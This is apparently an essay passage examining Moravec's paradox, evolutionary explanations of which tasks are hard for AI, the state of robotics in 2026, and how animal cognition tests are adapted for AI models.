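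A bigger difficulty for Moravec's argument is that chips reached his revised estimate of the brain's computing power, but robots using them still could not see and move like people. Carlsmith notes that by 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do up to 100 trillion operations a second, the number in that estimate. Training a system also takes far more computation than running it. Moravec knew that software would be a problem too, but his calculation measures only the power needed to run a finished program. Anyone who thinks evolution gave us an advantage at perception that a fast enough computer doesn't cancel has to explain what that advantage is.

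### What evolution could have passed on

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, agrees that Moravec captured something important but thinks that evolutionary age alone is not enough to explain how hard an ability is for computers. Basic communication is very old, for instance, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

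Erdil begins with how much information a person can inherit. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA, which he counts as 400 megabytes. (At two bits per letter it would be 750 megabytes, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Storing each one's strength in one byte would take 100 terabytes, about 250,000 times Erdil's figure for the genome. So our genes can specify the brain's general layout, the rules by which it learns, and some basic instincts, but not the strengths of its connections, which correspond to the numbers that developers set when they train a neural network.

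Moravec noticed the same mismatch in 1998. He wrote that an insect's genome is large enough to specify every connection among its roughly hundred thousand nerve cells, but a human genome is far too small to do this for 100 billion. That fits badly with his earlier description of the brain as containing a billion years of experience, because we can't have inherited much of that experience as knowledge. If evolution made us good at seeing, it did so mainly by improving how the brain learns to see.

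Erdil next compares a brain with an AI system in training. He estimates that the brain does between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, about as many as a single AI chip. By the age of 30, a person has lived for about a billion seconds, so their brain has done between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In 2024, training a leading AI system already took at least that much computation, and far more data. These systems were still worse than people at many tasks, so Erdil infers that the brain has better methods for learning those tasks. It doesn't have better methods for everything, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them.

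Erdil argues that the brain should have the largest advantage in skills that meet two conditions. The skill must be old, because selection needs many generations to improve a design, and it must have been valuable, meaning that animals that were better at it left more descendants. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too recent. Communication doesn't meet the second condition, because an animal gains little from signalling well when the others around it signal badly. This last claim seems too hasty for animals in general, since a songbird's success in mating can depend heavily on its song, but Erdil's argument only requires it to be true of our own ancestors.

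Since nobody can measure past selection directly, Erdil proposes inferring it from how little people differ in a trait, because strong selection over a long time leaves people much alike. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but he thinks one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons. The larger the gap between typical people and the best people with the same amount of training, the earlier he expects AI to automate the task. This also adds to Minsky's account of why the paradox is surprising, because we call a task easy when nearly everyone does it about equally well.

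Erdil's argument has two problems. He admits that it works only if evolution still had room to improve old skills, but his reason for thinking so is that AI still performs poorly at some of them, which is the fact he set out to explain. Variation between people also gives the wrong order in one of the most important cases. Nearly every adult can hold a conversation, while very few can do research in mathematics, so AI should have produced important new proofs before it could chat. Instead, ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and the major proofs came some years later. Erdil can explain this by the huge supply of written conversation, because he treats training data as a separate influence, but then variation between people didn't predict the order.

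Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's ideas to the whole American labour market. Three AI models rated some 19,000 work tasks on how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how much better the brain's methods are than AI's. Management, science and engineering scored highest for exposure to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction scored lowest. However, the ratings of how much performance varies are the models' guesses, not measurements. Schaal also acknowledges that his instructions to the models used software tasks as examples of high exposure, which may have influenced the ratings. His index therefore sets out Erdil's prediction in more detail but does not test it.

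### Erdil's predictions two years later

In December 2024 Erdil listed four kinds of work that he expected AI to automate relatively early, fully or in part, and contrasted them with jobs that demand dexterity. He did not rank the four.

| Kind of work | Erdil's expectation | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Early | Clearly right for mathematics |
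| Software engineering | Early | Right |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | AI produces all three, but there is no agreed test of quality |
| High-level management | Early in parts, mainly by making managers more productive | Hard to test |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | Right so far |

His best prediction was about mathematics. He wrote that the only obstacle there was a shortage of good training data and that companies could probably get around it. Less than two years later, as Williams reported, an Anthropic mathematician and the model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. For software, the evidence was already strong in 2025. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared fields by the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. METR estimated 50 to 200 minutes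 for software, science questions and mathematics contests, and lengths 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI had to operate a computer through its screen, as a person does.

The automation of physical work has gone roughly as Erdil expected. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that nearly all visible progress in AI is in work that can be done inside a computer, and that robots are mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos. Driving is the clearest exception. Erdil expected jobs that rely heavily on perception, as driving does, to be difficult to automate, but driverless cars were carrying passengers on public roads while companies still employed people for most office work. He could answer that driving is a new skill in evolutionary terms and that steering a car takes much less dexterity than repairing one.

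These successes do little to confirm the evolutionary explanation. By the end of 2024, language models could already write code and solve competition problems, while robots were far behind. Anyone who expected the existing gaps to continue would have made most of the same predictions.

### Testing the paradox

Erdil and Moravec both try to explain the paradox. In January 2026, Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology that there may be nothing to explain, because nobody had ever tested it. A proper test would take a sample of all possible tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot the results. Narayanan divides the plot into four quadrants:

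| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices |

AI researchers, he says, pay attention to only two of these. Soccer interests them because people prove that the skill is possible, and web search interests them because it is useful. Nobody writes papers about tic-tac-toe any more, and serious researchers avoid problems on which they see no hope of progress. If we leave out the tasks that are easy for both people and AI and those that are hard for both, the remaining tasks will seem to show a strong negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI, even if the full set does not. The paradox would then describe what researchers find interesting and could not predict anything.

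This is a good objection to the popular version of the paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, but it is weaker against what Moravec wrote. He compared reasoning tests and board games with the perception and movement of a one-year-old, and his claim about them can be true even if many other tasks are easy for both people and AI, or hard for both. However, this narrow claim doesn't help predict how AI will do on other tasks, such as writing a legal brief or managing a hospital.

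Several studies from 2026 come closer to the test that Narayanan wanted, because they compared difficulty for people and AI across a fixed set of tasks. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 puzzles of five kinds to three leading models and to people recruited online. The puzzles were easy enough for both to solve reliably, so the researchers measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Among puzzles of the same kind, those that took people longer also tended to make the models generate more text, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, because people and models had difficulty with different kinds. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest kind for people and the easiest for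 every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

Arithmetic is a young ability and finding a route is an old one, so this looks like a small example of Moravec's paradox. But the five kinds of puzzle give only five data points for the reversal, and adding one or two others could change it. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) found the opposite with six cognitive tasks designed for children. Tasks that were harder for children were generally harder for AI models too, and the agreement tended to be closer for larger and better models. The models still agreed with children less closely than two groups of children agreed with each other, apparently because the models were very good at vocabulary and very bad at mentally rotating objects.

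The other results are similarly mixed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on long computer tasks and measured human difficulty by the time a person would need. The agents found 76% of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours hard, but only 11% of those that would take less than half an hour easy, which the researchers attribute to demands on perception and interaction. *CogToM* (2026), a test of how well language models understand other minds, found that models and human experts mostly did well and badly on the same tasks. The greatest exceptions were questions about what someone can perceive, where the experts agreed on every answer but the models got fewer than 30% right.

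*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. People and AI models judged physical events in videos, and the correlation between the videos' difficulty for people and for the models was 0.38. On the videos that most people got wrong, people scored 31% and one model, V-JEPA2, scored 50%, which is close to guessing. Even a coin toss would have beaten people on these videos, because the researchers had picked them for people's failures, a small-scale example of the biased selection Narayanan criticizes.

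On this evidence, the popular version of the paradox is false. Tasks that are hard for people are usually hard for AI too, at least when the tasks compared are of the same kind. The exceptions often involve perception or spatial thinking, as we would expect from Moravec's narrower claim. None of these studies tested movement, which is the other half of his claim.

### Is reasoning easy for AI?

Narayanan also disputes the paradox's claim that reasoning is easy for AI. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which worked out how to stack blocks by following explicit rules. Such programs did well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete, but failed elsewhere. Reasoning about open-ended problems requires common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves consider hard for AI. Narayanan concludes that reasoning in fields such as law and scientific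 research is "still very much unsolved."

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec listed common-sense knowledge with perception among the things computers did a million times worse than people, and complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. His claim that reasoning is easy for computers applied only to narrow areas. Programs have since picked up a great deal of common sense from text without first learning to see or move, which neither Moravec nor the makers of STRIPS expected.

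That also bears on Narayanan's guess about where the evolutionary argument goes wrong. He suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath it. Yet models that work on research mathematics still miscount coffee mugs in a picture. Whatever they have learned from human writing, they evidently did not need reliable vision to do mathematics.

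Narayanan's claim that scientific research is unsolved now looks weak for mathematics. His essay appeared only ten months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported. Wang and colleagues, two of whom work in Stanford's mathematics department, conclude from the recent breakthroughs that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers. Narayanan could reply that mathematics is a closed domain, since a computer can check every step of a proof. But that is true only of checking proofs. Most of the work is finding good ideas, and the rules of logic don't determine which ones to try.

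The results fit another of his suggestions much better. He proposes that AI has trouble with legal reasoning because it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which ones are good, as a chess program can with its moves. Proof-checking software gives mathematics that kind of feedback. Evidence from outside mathematics fits too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models did much worse on messier, less structured tasks, and METR warned that most benchmark tasks are easy to score and therefore easy to improve on through training. Both findings date from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed. But if quick feedback is what matters, AI will be better at some kinds of reasoning than others, and evolutionary age can't explain that difference because all reasoning evolved equally recently.

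### Vision and the risk of false comfort

Narayanan's last objection is that AI has already succeeded at one kind of task the paradox classes as hard. Computer vision was a standard example of something too difficult for AI until deep learning brought a breakthrough in object recognition. The ideas behind deep learning mostly dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, but the breakthrough came only after researchers started using graphics processors, chips that carry out many calculations at once. Narayanan argues that a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics at any time, so telling people that robots won't affect their jobs or safety soon because robotics is hard gives them false comfort.

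Moravec misjudged the method, listing neural nets in 1991 among the 1980s fads that produced simple demonstrations and then got bogged down on real problems. But he was right to say, from the 1970s on, that computers were far too slow to see. By Narayanan's own account, the breakthrough had to wait for faster hardware. On this point, the history of vision supports Moravec's retina calculation better than it supports McCarthy's belief that only new theory was missing.

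Deep learning has also not solved all of vision. Carlsmith warned in 2020 that the brain's visual areas do more than sort photographs into categories, since they also take part in prediction, learning and the control of movement. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 17 visual tasks, such as counting faces or separate regions in an image. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems and scored zero on 11 tasks, while three people averaged 96%. Such a test can reveal a serious weakness, but not how common it is in everyday use. METR points out that the designers of some visual puzzle collections deliberately chose problems that are harder for AI than for people.

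Narayanan's warning about false comfort still holds despite these replies, because a capability that lags behind others can still be improving quickly. METR found that AI's ability to operate a computer through its screen was roughly two years behind its ability to write software, but was improving about as fast. Part of the lag may have had little to do with perception, since agents that read a web page's underlying code instead of looking at the screen also did poorly. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with the measure METR used doubling about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software and reasoning. Computer use and driving both depend on perception, so a forecaster relying on the evolutionary argument would expect both to come late, but couldn't tell from it which would be two years late and which would take much longer.

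## Moravec's two forecasts and the state of robots

Moravec used evolution both to explain why robots lagged behind reasoning programs and to forecast how they would catch up. Several of his dates have passed, so we can compare those forecasts with what robots can do.

### From slug to lizard

In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec described four generations of "universal robots", machines that would run programs for many kinds of physical work. The first, due between 2000 and 2010, would have the brain power of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". If it kept banging its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef, its owner would have to move the robot or ask the manufacturer for a fix.

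The second generation (2010 to 2020) would learn as a small mammal does. Its program would offer alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the left hand or the right. A "pain" system would make it less likely to repeat choices that led to collisions, and a "pleasure" system would favour those that led to good work. The third generation (2020 to 2030) would simulate its surroundings and use the simulation to rehearse a whole recipe before cooking it, which might make it as smart as a monkey. The fourth (2030 to 2040) would reason like a person.

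In *Robots* (Moravec, 2000), a set of slides with notes, he extended the comparison back to the earliest mobile robots and moved some of the dates:

| Year | Robot | Moravec's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Elsie, a "tortoise" that steered towards a light to recharge | Bacterium |
| Early 1960s | Hopkins Beast, which found wall sockets and plugged itself in | Single-celled animal such as an amoeba |
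| 1970 | Stanford Cart, which followed white lines | First animals with nervous systems |
| 1980 | Stanford Cart, now mapping obstacles | Slug |
| 1990 | Robots that mapped their surroundings by sonar | Tiny fish or medium-sized insect |
| 2000 | Robots that built 3D maps from camera images | Guppy |
| 2020 (forecast) | Universal robots for simple chores | Lizard |
| 2030 (forecast) | Robots that learn from experience | Larger mammal |
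| Later (forecast) | Robots that imagine, then robots that reason | Small primate, then human |

The Cart was rated "sluglike" because it took five hours to cover 30 metres. Moravec estimated that the largest animal nervous systems had doubled in size about every fifteen million years since the Cambrian period, while the processing power of robot controllers doubled every year or two. By his estimate, robots were repeating evolution about ten million times as fast and would be able to do every human task by the middle of the century.

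The animals in this scheme mostly stand for amounts of computing power, which Moravec estimated from brain size and his retina calculation. They are less accurate as descriptions of behaviour. His lizard-level robot can't learn from reward, but real lizards and even flatworms can. His dates also changed. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, written in 2008, he expected human-sized, lizard-like robots by 2010, a date ten years earlier than the one in his slides, and robots with human intellect by 2040.

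### The flooded landscape

Moravec's other forecast puts the abilities in nearly the opposite order. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compares the performance of computers to water slowly rising over a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the high peaks. The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks. It had just reached the foothills, since the chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

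Reasoning comes last in one forecast and well before walking in the other. The forecasts are consistent because they describe different machines. Moravec expected robots to progress through the animal levels, starting with the lowest, while a separate industry improved reasoning programs on ordinary computers. He expected those programs to be "quite superhuman" by the 2030s.

His third generation of robots would then allow the two to merge. Reasoning programs needed small amounts of clean information prepared by people, and the output of a robot's camera was far too large and noisy for them. A robot with a good simulator would turn that output into tidy facts, such as that a knife is on the countertop. A reasoning program could work with those facts, so engineers could join it to the robot and get a machine with most human abilities.

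Moravec gave his reasons for pursuing robots, even though work on reasoning was going so well, in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson published as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). He thought McCarthy and other founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of what makes us smart is unconscious and rests on an enormous store of knowledge that robots would have to build up in stages, as animals had.

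Language models depend on an enormous store of knowledge, as Moravec expected. But they acquired it from text, which consists mostly of what people consciously chose to put into words.

### Brooks, Dennett and whole animals

Moravec expected robots to repeat the course of evolution while other people worked on reasoning. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the whole field of AI should start with simple animals. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", he pointed out that life took about three billion years to produce insects and less than half a billion more to get from insects to people, who have had writing for only about 5,000 years. He inferred that the hard part is moving around and sensing the world well enough to survive, and that language, expert knowledge and reason are fairly simple once a creature can do that.

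*The attentional spotlight*, by a former member of Brooks's project to build a humanoid robot called Cog, describes Brooks's original plan. His group would build some insects, then an iguana, then a cat and, if the cat went well, possibly a human.

Brooks's inference from the dates is weak. Evolution has no goal, so reasoning may have appeared late because it seldom helped animals survive, in which case its late appearance is little evidence of how hard it is to build. The dates also fit the opposite conclusion, that reasoning is so difficult that evolution needed more than three billion years to produce it. If we take Brooks's argument as advice about what to build first, the history of AI counts against it, because language models learned to prove theorems before anyone had built a robot with the all-round competence of an iguana.

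The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed something similar in *Why Not the Whole Iguana?* (1978). AI researchers at the time were modelling isolated pieces of human ability, such as playing chess or understanding simple stories. Dennett suggested modelling a whole, much simpler creature, real or imaginary, because its abilities would have to work together. His proposal holds up better than Brooks's because it is about how to understand minds and doesn't depend on reasoning being easy.

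### Cats, squirrels and ghosts

Some leading AI researchers still want to match animal intelligence first. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has often said that AI systems understand the physical world less well than a house cat does. In 2024 he wrote that we need the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a cat before we urgently work out how to control machines much smarter than people. He wants AI to learn a "world model" largely by watching video. The model would predict what will happen next and what an action would change, much like the simulator in Moravec's third generation of robots.

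Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, since language is only a thin layer on top. He criticizes language models for learning to imitate what people wrote, whereas a squirrel learns by trying things and finding out what happens.

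Andrej Karpathy replied to Sutton a few days later in an essay called "Animals vs Ghosts". He points out that a newborn zebra can run within hours, so it can't have learned to do so by trial and error. Evolution supplied most of the skill. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they train on human text as a rough substitute. Karpathy calls the result a ghost, because it is a kind of imitation of the people who wrote the text and came about very differently from an animal. He accepts that further training might make ghosts more like animals. But if he is right about their origin, we have no reason to expect AI to reach a squirrel's level before it reaches ours.

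*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for Epoch AI, reports that every leading company working on the hardest handling tasks now begins with a large pretrained model. Many of these models started with language and images, and the companies then trained them to produce movements. Others learned from video, simulation or recordings of robots. In one comparison, the Toyota Research Institute found that a pretrained model did at least as well as specialist programs on nearly all tasks.

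Robots have also learned in the way Sutton favours. In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), the roboticist Joydeep Biswas says that most modern humanoid robots use walking controllers that were trained, often in simulation, rather than designed by hand. In simulation, a robot can fall millions of times without damage.

### Getting around and handling things

Demonstration videos are poor evidence of what robots can do. As Newman points out, a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, be filmed in a room arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle, and play at a misleading speed. Success rates and commercial use are better evidence.

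Robots are much better at getting around than at using their hands. By February 2026, according to Rivière and Denain, robots were delivering food in several cities, carrying goods through warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure. Most tasks that involved handling or assembling objects were still in the laboratory. The survey rated these industrial tasks:

| Task | Rating | Best evidence |
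|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied warehouse goods | In commercial use | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory | About 95% accurate for an hour, four times slower than a worker |
| Inserting small objects, such as a key in a lock | Severe limits | About five times slower than a person, with no test on unfamiliar locks |
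| Connecting the cables inside a computer | Severe limits | No robot had attempted the whole task |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positioned one type of plank while a person did the screwing |

Warehouse picking works because a company can design the warehouse around the robot, and it can do the same with a factory. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the sewing technology company Aitu says its robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, but only with one type of product and fabric. Another company says its robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. The Chinese government aims to be able to deploy such robots by the ten thousand by the end of 2026, but so far they are entering factories one repetitive task at a time.

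Homes are harder for robots because every home is different and people keep moving things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put robots' success rate on household tasks at 12%. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a test built around 1,000 household activities, where the best team completed 12.4% of its tasks in full. On RLBench, an older test with simpler tasks, the best method reached 89.4%. Both tests take place in simulation, so neither measures how often robots fail in people's homes.

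The best numbers from real homes come from the robot maker Figure. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoid robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never encountered. The trials covered tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a robot had to finish the whole task to succeed. Figure ran the trials and chose the tasks, so the robots may do worse at other chores. Even so, they improve on robots that work only where they trained.

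Two recent tests show where the robots' control programs fail. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test, found that the programs did fairly well at coarse movements, such as sweeping up rubbish or putting glasses on a shelf, but almost never managed to plug in a charger or drive a screw. They often got partway, so they seem to have understood the task and failed at the precise movement. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five programs on tasks that require common sense about objects, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell below 20% when something hid or covered the object and to zero when the object was inside a container. The researchers suspect the training data, because programs with quite different designs failed in the same ways. All had trained on the same collection of robot recordings, which has few examples of this kind.

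Robot hands are part of the problem. A human hand can move in roughly two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Newman writes that some robot hands match it in one respect, but none combine its flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but the sensors don't survive heavy use. He also lists other unsolved problems, including picking out an object in a cluttered scene, changing a plan when a bolt sticks, and knowing where a household keeps its supplies. Brooks, who later founded companies that made factory robots, has become one of the best-known sceptics about humanoids. He argues that they won't learn dexterity from videos of people at work, because a video doesn't record what the hands feel.

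### The World Humanoid Robot Games

The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, tested running and practical work in public. The winner of the 100 metres took 21.5 seconds in 2025. The 2026 winner took 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Several finalists, including the winner, then crashed into a padded barrier, and staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers. The winning time over 1,500 metres fell from more than six and a half minutes to 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026). The human record is 3 minutes 26 seconds.

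The practical contests went less smoothly. *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026) describes one at a Beijing fire station, where each robot had half an hour to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Three of the 12 teams that competed that day finished. Rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision, and one of the successful robots needed two attempts to aim the extinguisher.

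In the household contest, a robot had to interrupt its chores to bring in a parcel, then resume where it had stopped. If a person stepped in to help, the robot got only half marks for the whole run (Tao, 2026, *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*). Competitions like this are harder to stage-manage than a video, though they still attract teams that have prepared for known tasks.

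In Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, says that with enough training data, success rates in a controlled setting can approach 100%, but they can fall sharply when the object or the room changes. He thinks robotics will have its "ChatGPT moment" when a robot can enter an unfamiliar place and complete about 80% of everyday tasks on request, which he expects in two to ten years. Figure's 56% covers a few chores rather than everyday tasks in general, so it may be further from that threshold than it looks.

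### Scoring the animal stages

Here is how Moravec's stages compare with robots in late 2026:

| Stage | When Moravec expected it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish: maps new places and finds its way around them | 2000s | Reached, and in wide commercial use |
| Lizard: one machine does most simple chores | 2000s in the 1991 forecast, 2020 in the 2000 forecast | Late. Different robots do different chores, but none does most of them reliably |
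| Small mammal: learns on the job from reward and punishment | 2010s, later changed to about 2030 | Mostly not reached. Robots do most of their learning before they start work |
| Monkey: rehearses in simulation | 2020s, later changed to after 2030 | The method is in use, but robots are nowhere near as capable as a monkey |
| Human: reasons | 2030s, later changed to mid-century | Reasoning programs are early, and some robots already use them |

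Moravec's most accurate predictions were about navigation. He predicted self-guided industrial vehicles and then a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a home, plans its own routes and empties its own dustbag. Both are now ordinary products. He was much too optimistic about the lizard stage, partly because of the tasks he assigned to it. In 1991 he expected the first universal robots to clean bathrooms, tune up cars and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. These jobs need something like a primate's hands, so matching a lizard's brain would not be enough. By early 2026 no robot had attempted a complete recipe for pasta or salad.

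Parts of the later stages have begun before robots have completed the lizard stage. Moravec expected rehearsal in simulation to come with monkey-level robots, but engineers now use it to teach robots to walk, which lizards can do. The merger with reasoning programs has also begun early. Rivière and Denain note that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, which help to work out what needs doing and track progress through a task. Moravec thought the merger would first require a good simulator, because reasoning programs couldn't use camera images. Many of today's models can use them, though imperfectly.

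Moravec also said what would prove him wrong. If computing power was not enough, he wrote in Scientific American, robots would still lack some skills after computers had matched the whole brain. Chips reached his estimate of the brain's computing power years ago, and robots still lack many skills. He could reply that his estimate was too low, or that the problem is the robots' hands.

Missing knowledge is probably a large part of the answer. Figure's robots completed 56% of the household trials when their training included the company's recordings of human behaviour, but only 9% when it didn't. Hanson raised this possibility in 1998, when he objected that an ability limited by a program's knowledge need not improve as fast as computer hardware.

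### Did robots follow the animal order?

Physical skills have arrived in robots in roughly the order in which they evolved in animals. Fish were finding their way around more than 500 million years ago, while fine control of the hands came much later, with the primates. Robots likewise learned to get around before they could use their hands well. But two skills would arrive in the same order half the time by chance, so this is very little evidence of a link to evolution.

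Engineering offers a simpler explanation. A delivery robot mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a robot that plugs in a cable has to touch things in exactly the right way. What robots can practise in simulation also matters. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of robot tests that uses both simulated and real tasks, warns that simulators don't fully capture what happens when objects make contact. That probably holds back hands more than legs, because feet mostly touch the ground while hands have to handle thousands of different objects. If so, better simulators could let hands catch up quickly.

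The match no longer holds once we include mental abilities. Many robots can now follow instructions in ordinary English, one of the last abilities to evolve in the human lineage, but the programs that control them fail when an object is inside a container. Moravec forecast that robots would dust two generations before they could hold a simple conversation about the house. In 2026, building a robot that can discuss dusting is much easier than building one that can reliably dust an unfamiliar home.

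## Animal cognition tests given to AI models

The dates in the evolutionary sequence come largely from laboratory tests, such as mazes and searches for hidden food. Researchers have begun to give the same kinds of test to AI models. In one respect, models are easier to compare with animals than robots are, because a robot with clumsy hands can fail a task even when its program has chosen the right action. But animal tests rely on many things that a model lacks, such as hunger, a sense of smell and a fear of shocks, and whatever replaces them can change the result.

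### Rebuilding an experiment for a machine

In a typical experiment, an animal enters an unfamiliar apparatus, finds food or gets a shock, and tries again. Researchers can't tell the animal what to do. To run the experiment on a model, they replace the apparatus with a simulation, the food with points, and the animal's movements with a short list of commands.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation built for giving animal cognition tests to AI models. It is a three-dimensional computer game in which the player is a ball, one unit wide, in a fenced arena 40 units across. Some objects stand for food and others for punishments such as electric shocks, and researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. To test object permanence, for example, they freeze the player while a green reward ball drops behind a wall, then see whether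 the player looks for it. People can play the same game with a keyboard, so researchers can compare children and AI systems on identical tasks.

However good the simulation, language models learn differently from animals during a test. A rat's brain changes from one trial to the next, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed after training. The model can improve only by reading a record of what it has done so far, so it can learn less when researchers show it less of that record. Unlike a rat, it has probably also read about the experiment, since psychologists have described the standard rodent mazes in many articles.

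### Judging a model too harshly or too kindly

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that a test designed for one kind of mind can lead researchers to misjudge whether another kind has an ability. For example, psychologists once denied that dogs had object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. In their test, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there, and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat. Later work found that the container distracted them, so they tracked it instead of the treat. Other tests now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

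Language models have a similar problem with long sums. Software cuts the text into chunks called tokens before the model receives it, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. When the model adds two long numbers, their tokens may not line up in columns. Reducing this problem makes models much better at such sums, so many of their errors come from how the question is presented. Macphail would have called both the container and the tokens contextual variables.

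The best-known case of overestimating an animal's abilities is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers with his hoof. He was responding to slight cues that his owner unknowingly gave. Voudouris and colleagues compare him with neural networks that recognise objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people. Changes to a picture that no person would notice can make these networks fail badly, apparently because they rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

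Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use lessons like these to propose five principles for testing language models. Researchers should look hard for other explanations of a success, check that it holds when the materials change, study how a model fails as well as how often, avoid assuming that similar behaviour has a similar cause, and adapt the test to give the subject a fair chance.

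In a 1967 study, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched one they had just seen. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose, not a general idea of matching. Pigeons memorise the answers when trained with a set of 24 pictures but learn the general rule when trained with 768, so a researcher who used only the small set would wrongly conclude that pigeons can't learn to match. Testing with new materials matters even more for language models, which may have been trained on a published test and its answers.

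### Transitive inference

The principles can conflict, because a change that rules out one explanation for success may also make the test less suitable for the subject. The case study in *Position* on transitive inference is an example. Transitive inference means working out that A beats C from the facts that A beats B and B beats C. According to Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*, most animals tested on this, from primates to birds to insects, do very well.

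Rane and colleagues gave the problem to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in several forms. In the written forms, the model read a series of comparisons and then answered questions about pairs it had not seen compared. For the last form, the researchers copied the standard animal procedure, arranging seven unrelated words in a secret order and showing the model two neighbouring words at a time. The model chose one and was told only whether it was correct. It saw each of the six neighbouring pairs ten times, and had learned them after seeing each three to five times. The researchers then tested it on new pairs that left out the two end words, such as the second word with the sixth.

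| Form of the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three items in writing | 100% |
| Seven animals in writing, in true order of size | 97% |
| Seven strings of random characters in writing | 92% |
| Seven animals in writing, in false order of size | 78% |
| Seven words, learned only from feedback | 40%, close to guessing |

In the written forms with longer lists, GPT-4o did better on items far apart in the order than on items close together, as people, pigeons and monkeys do.

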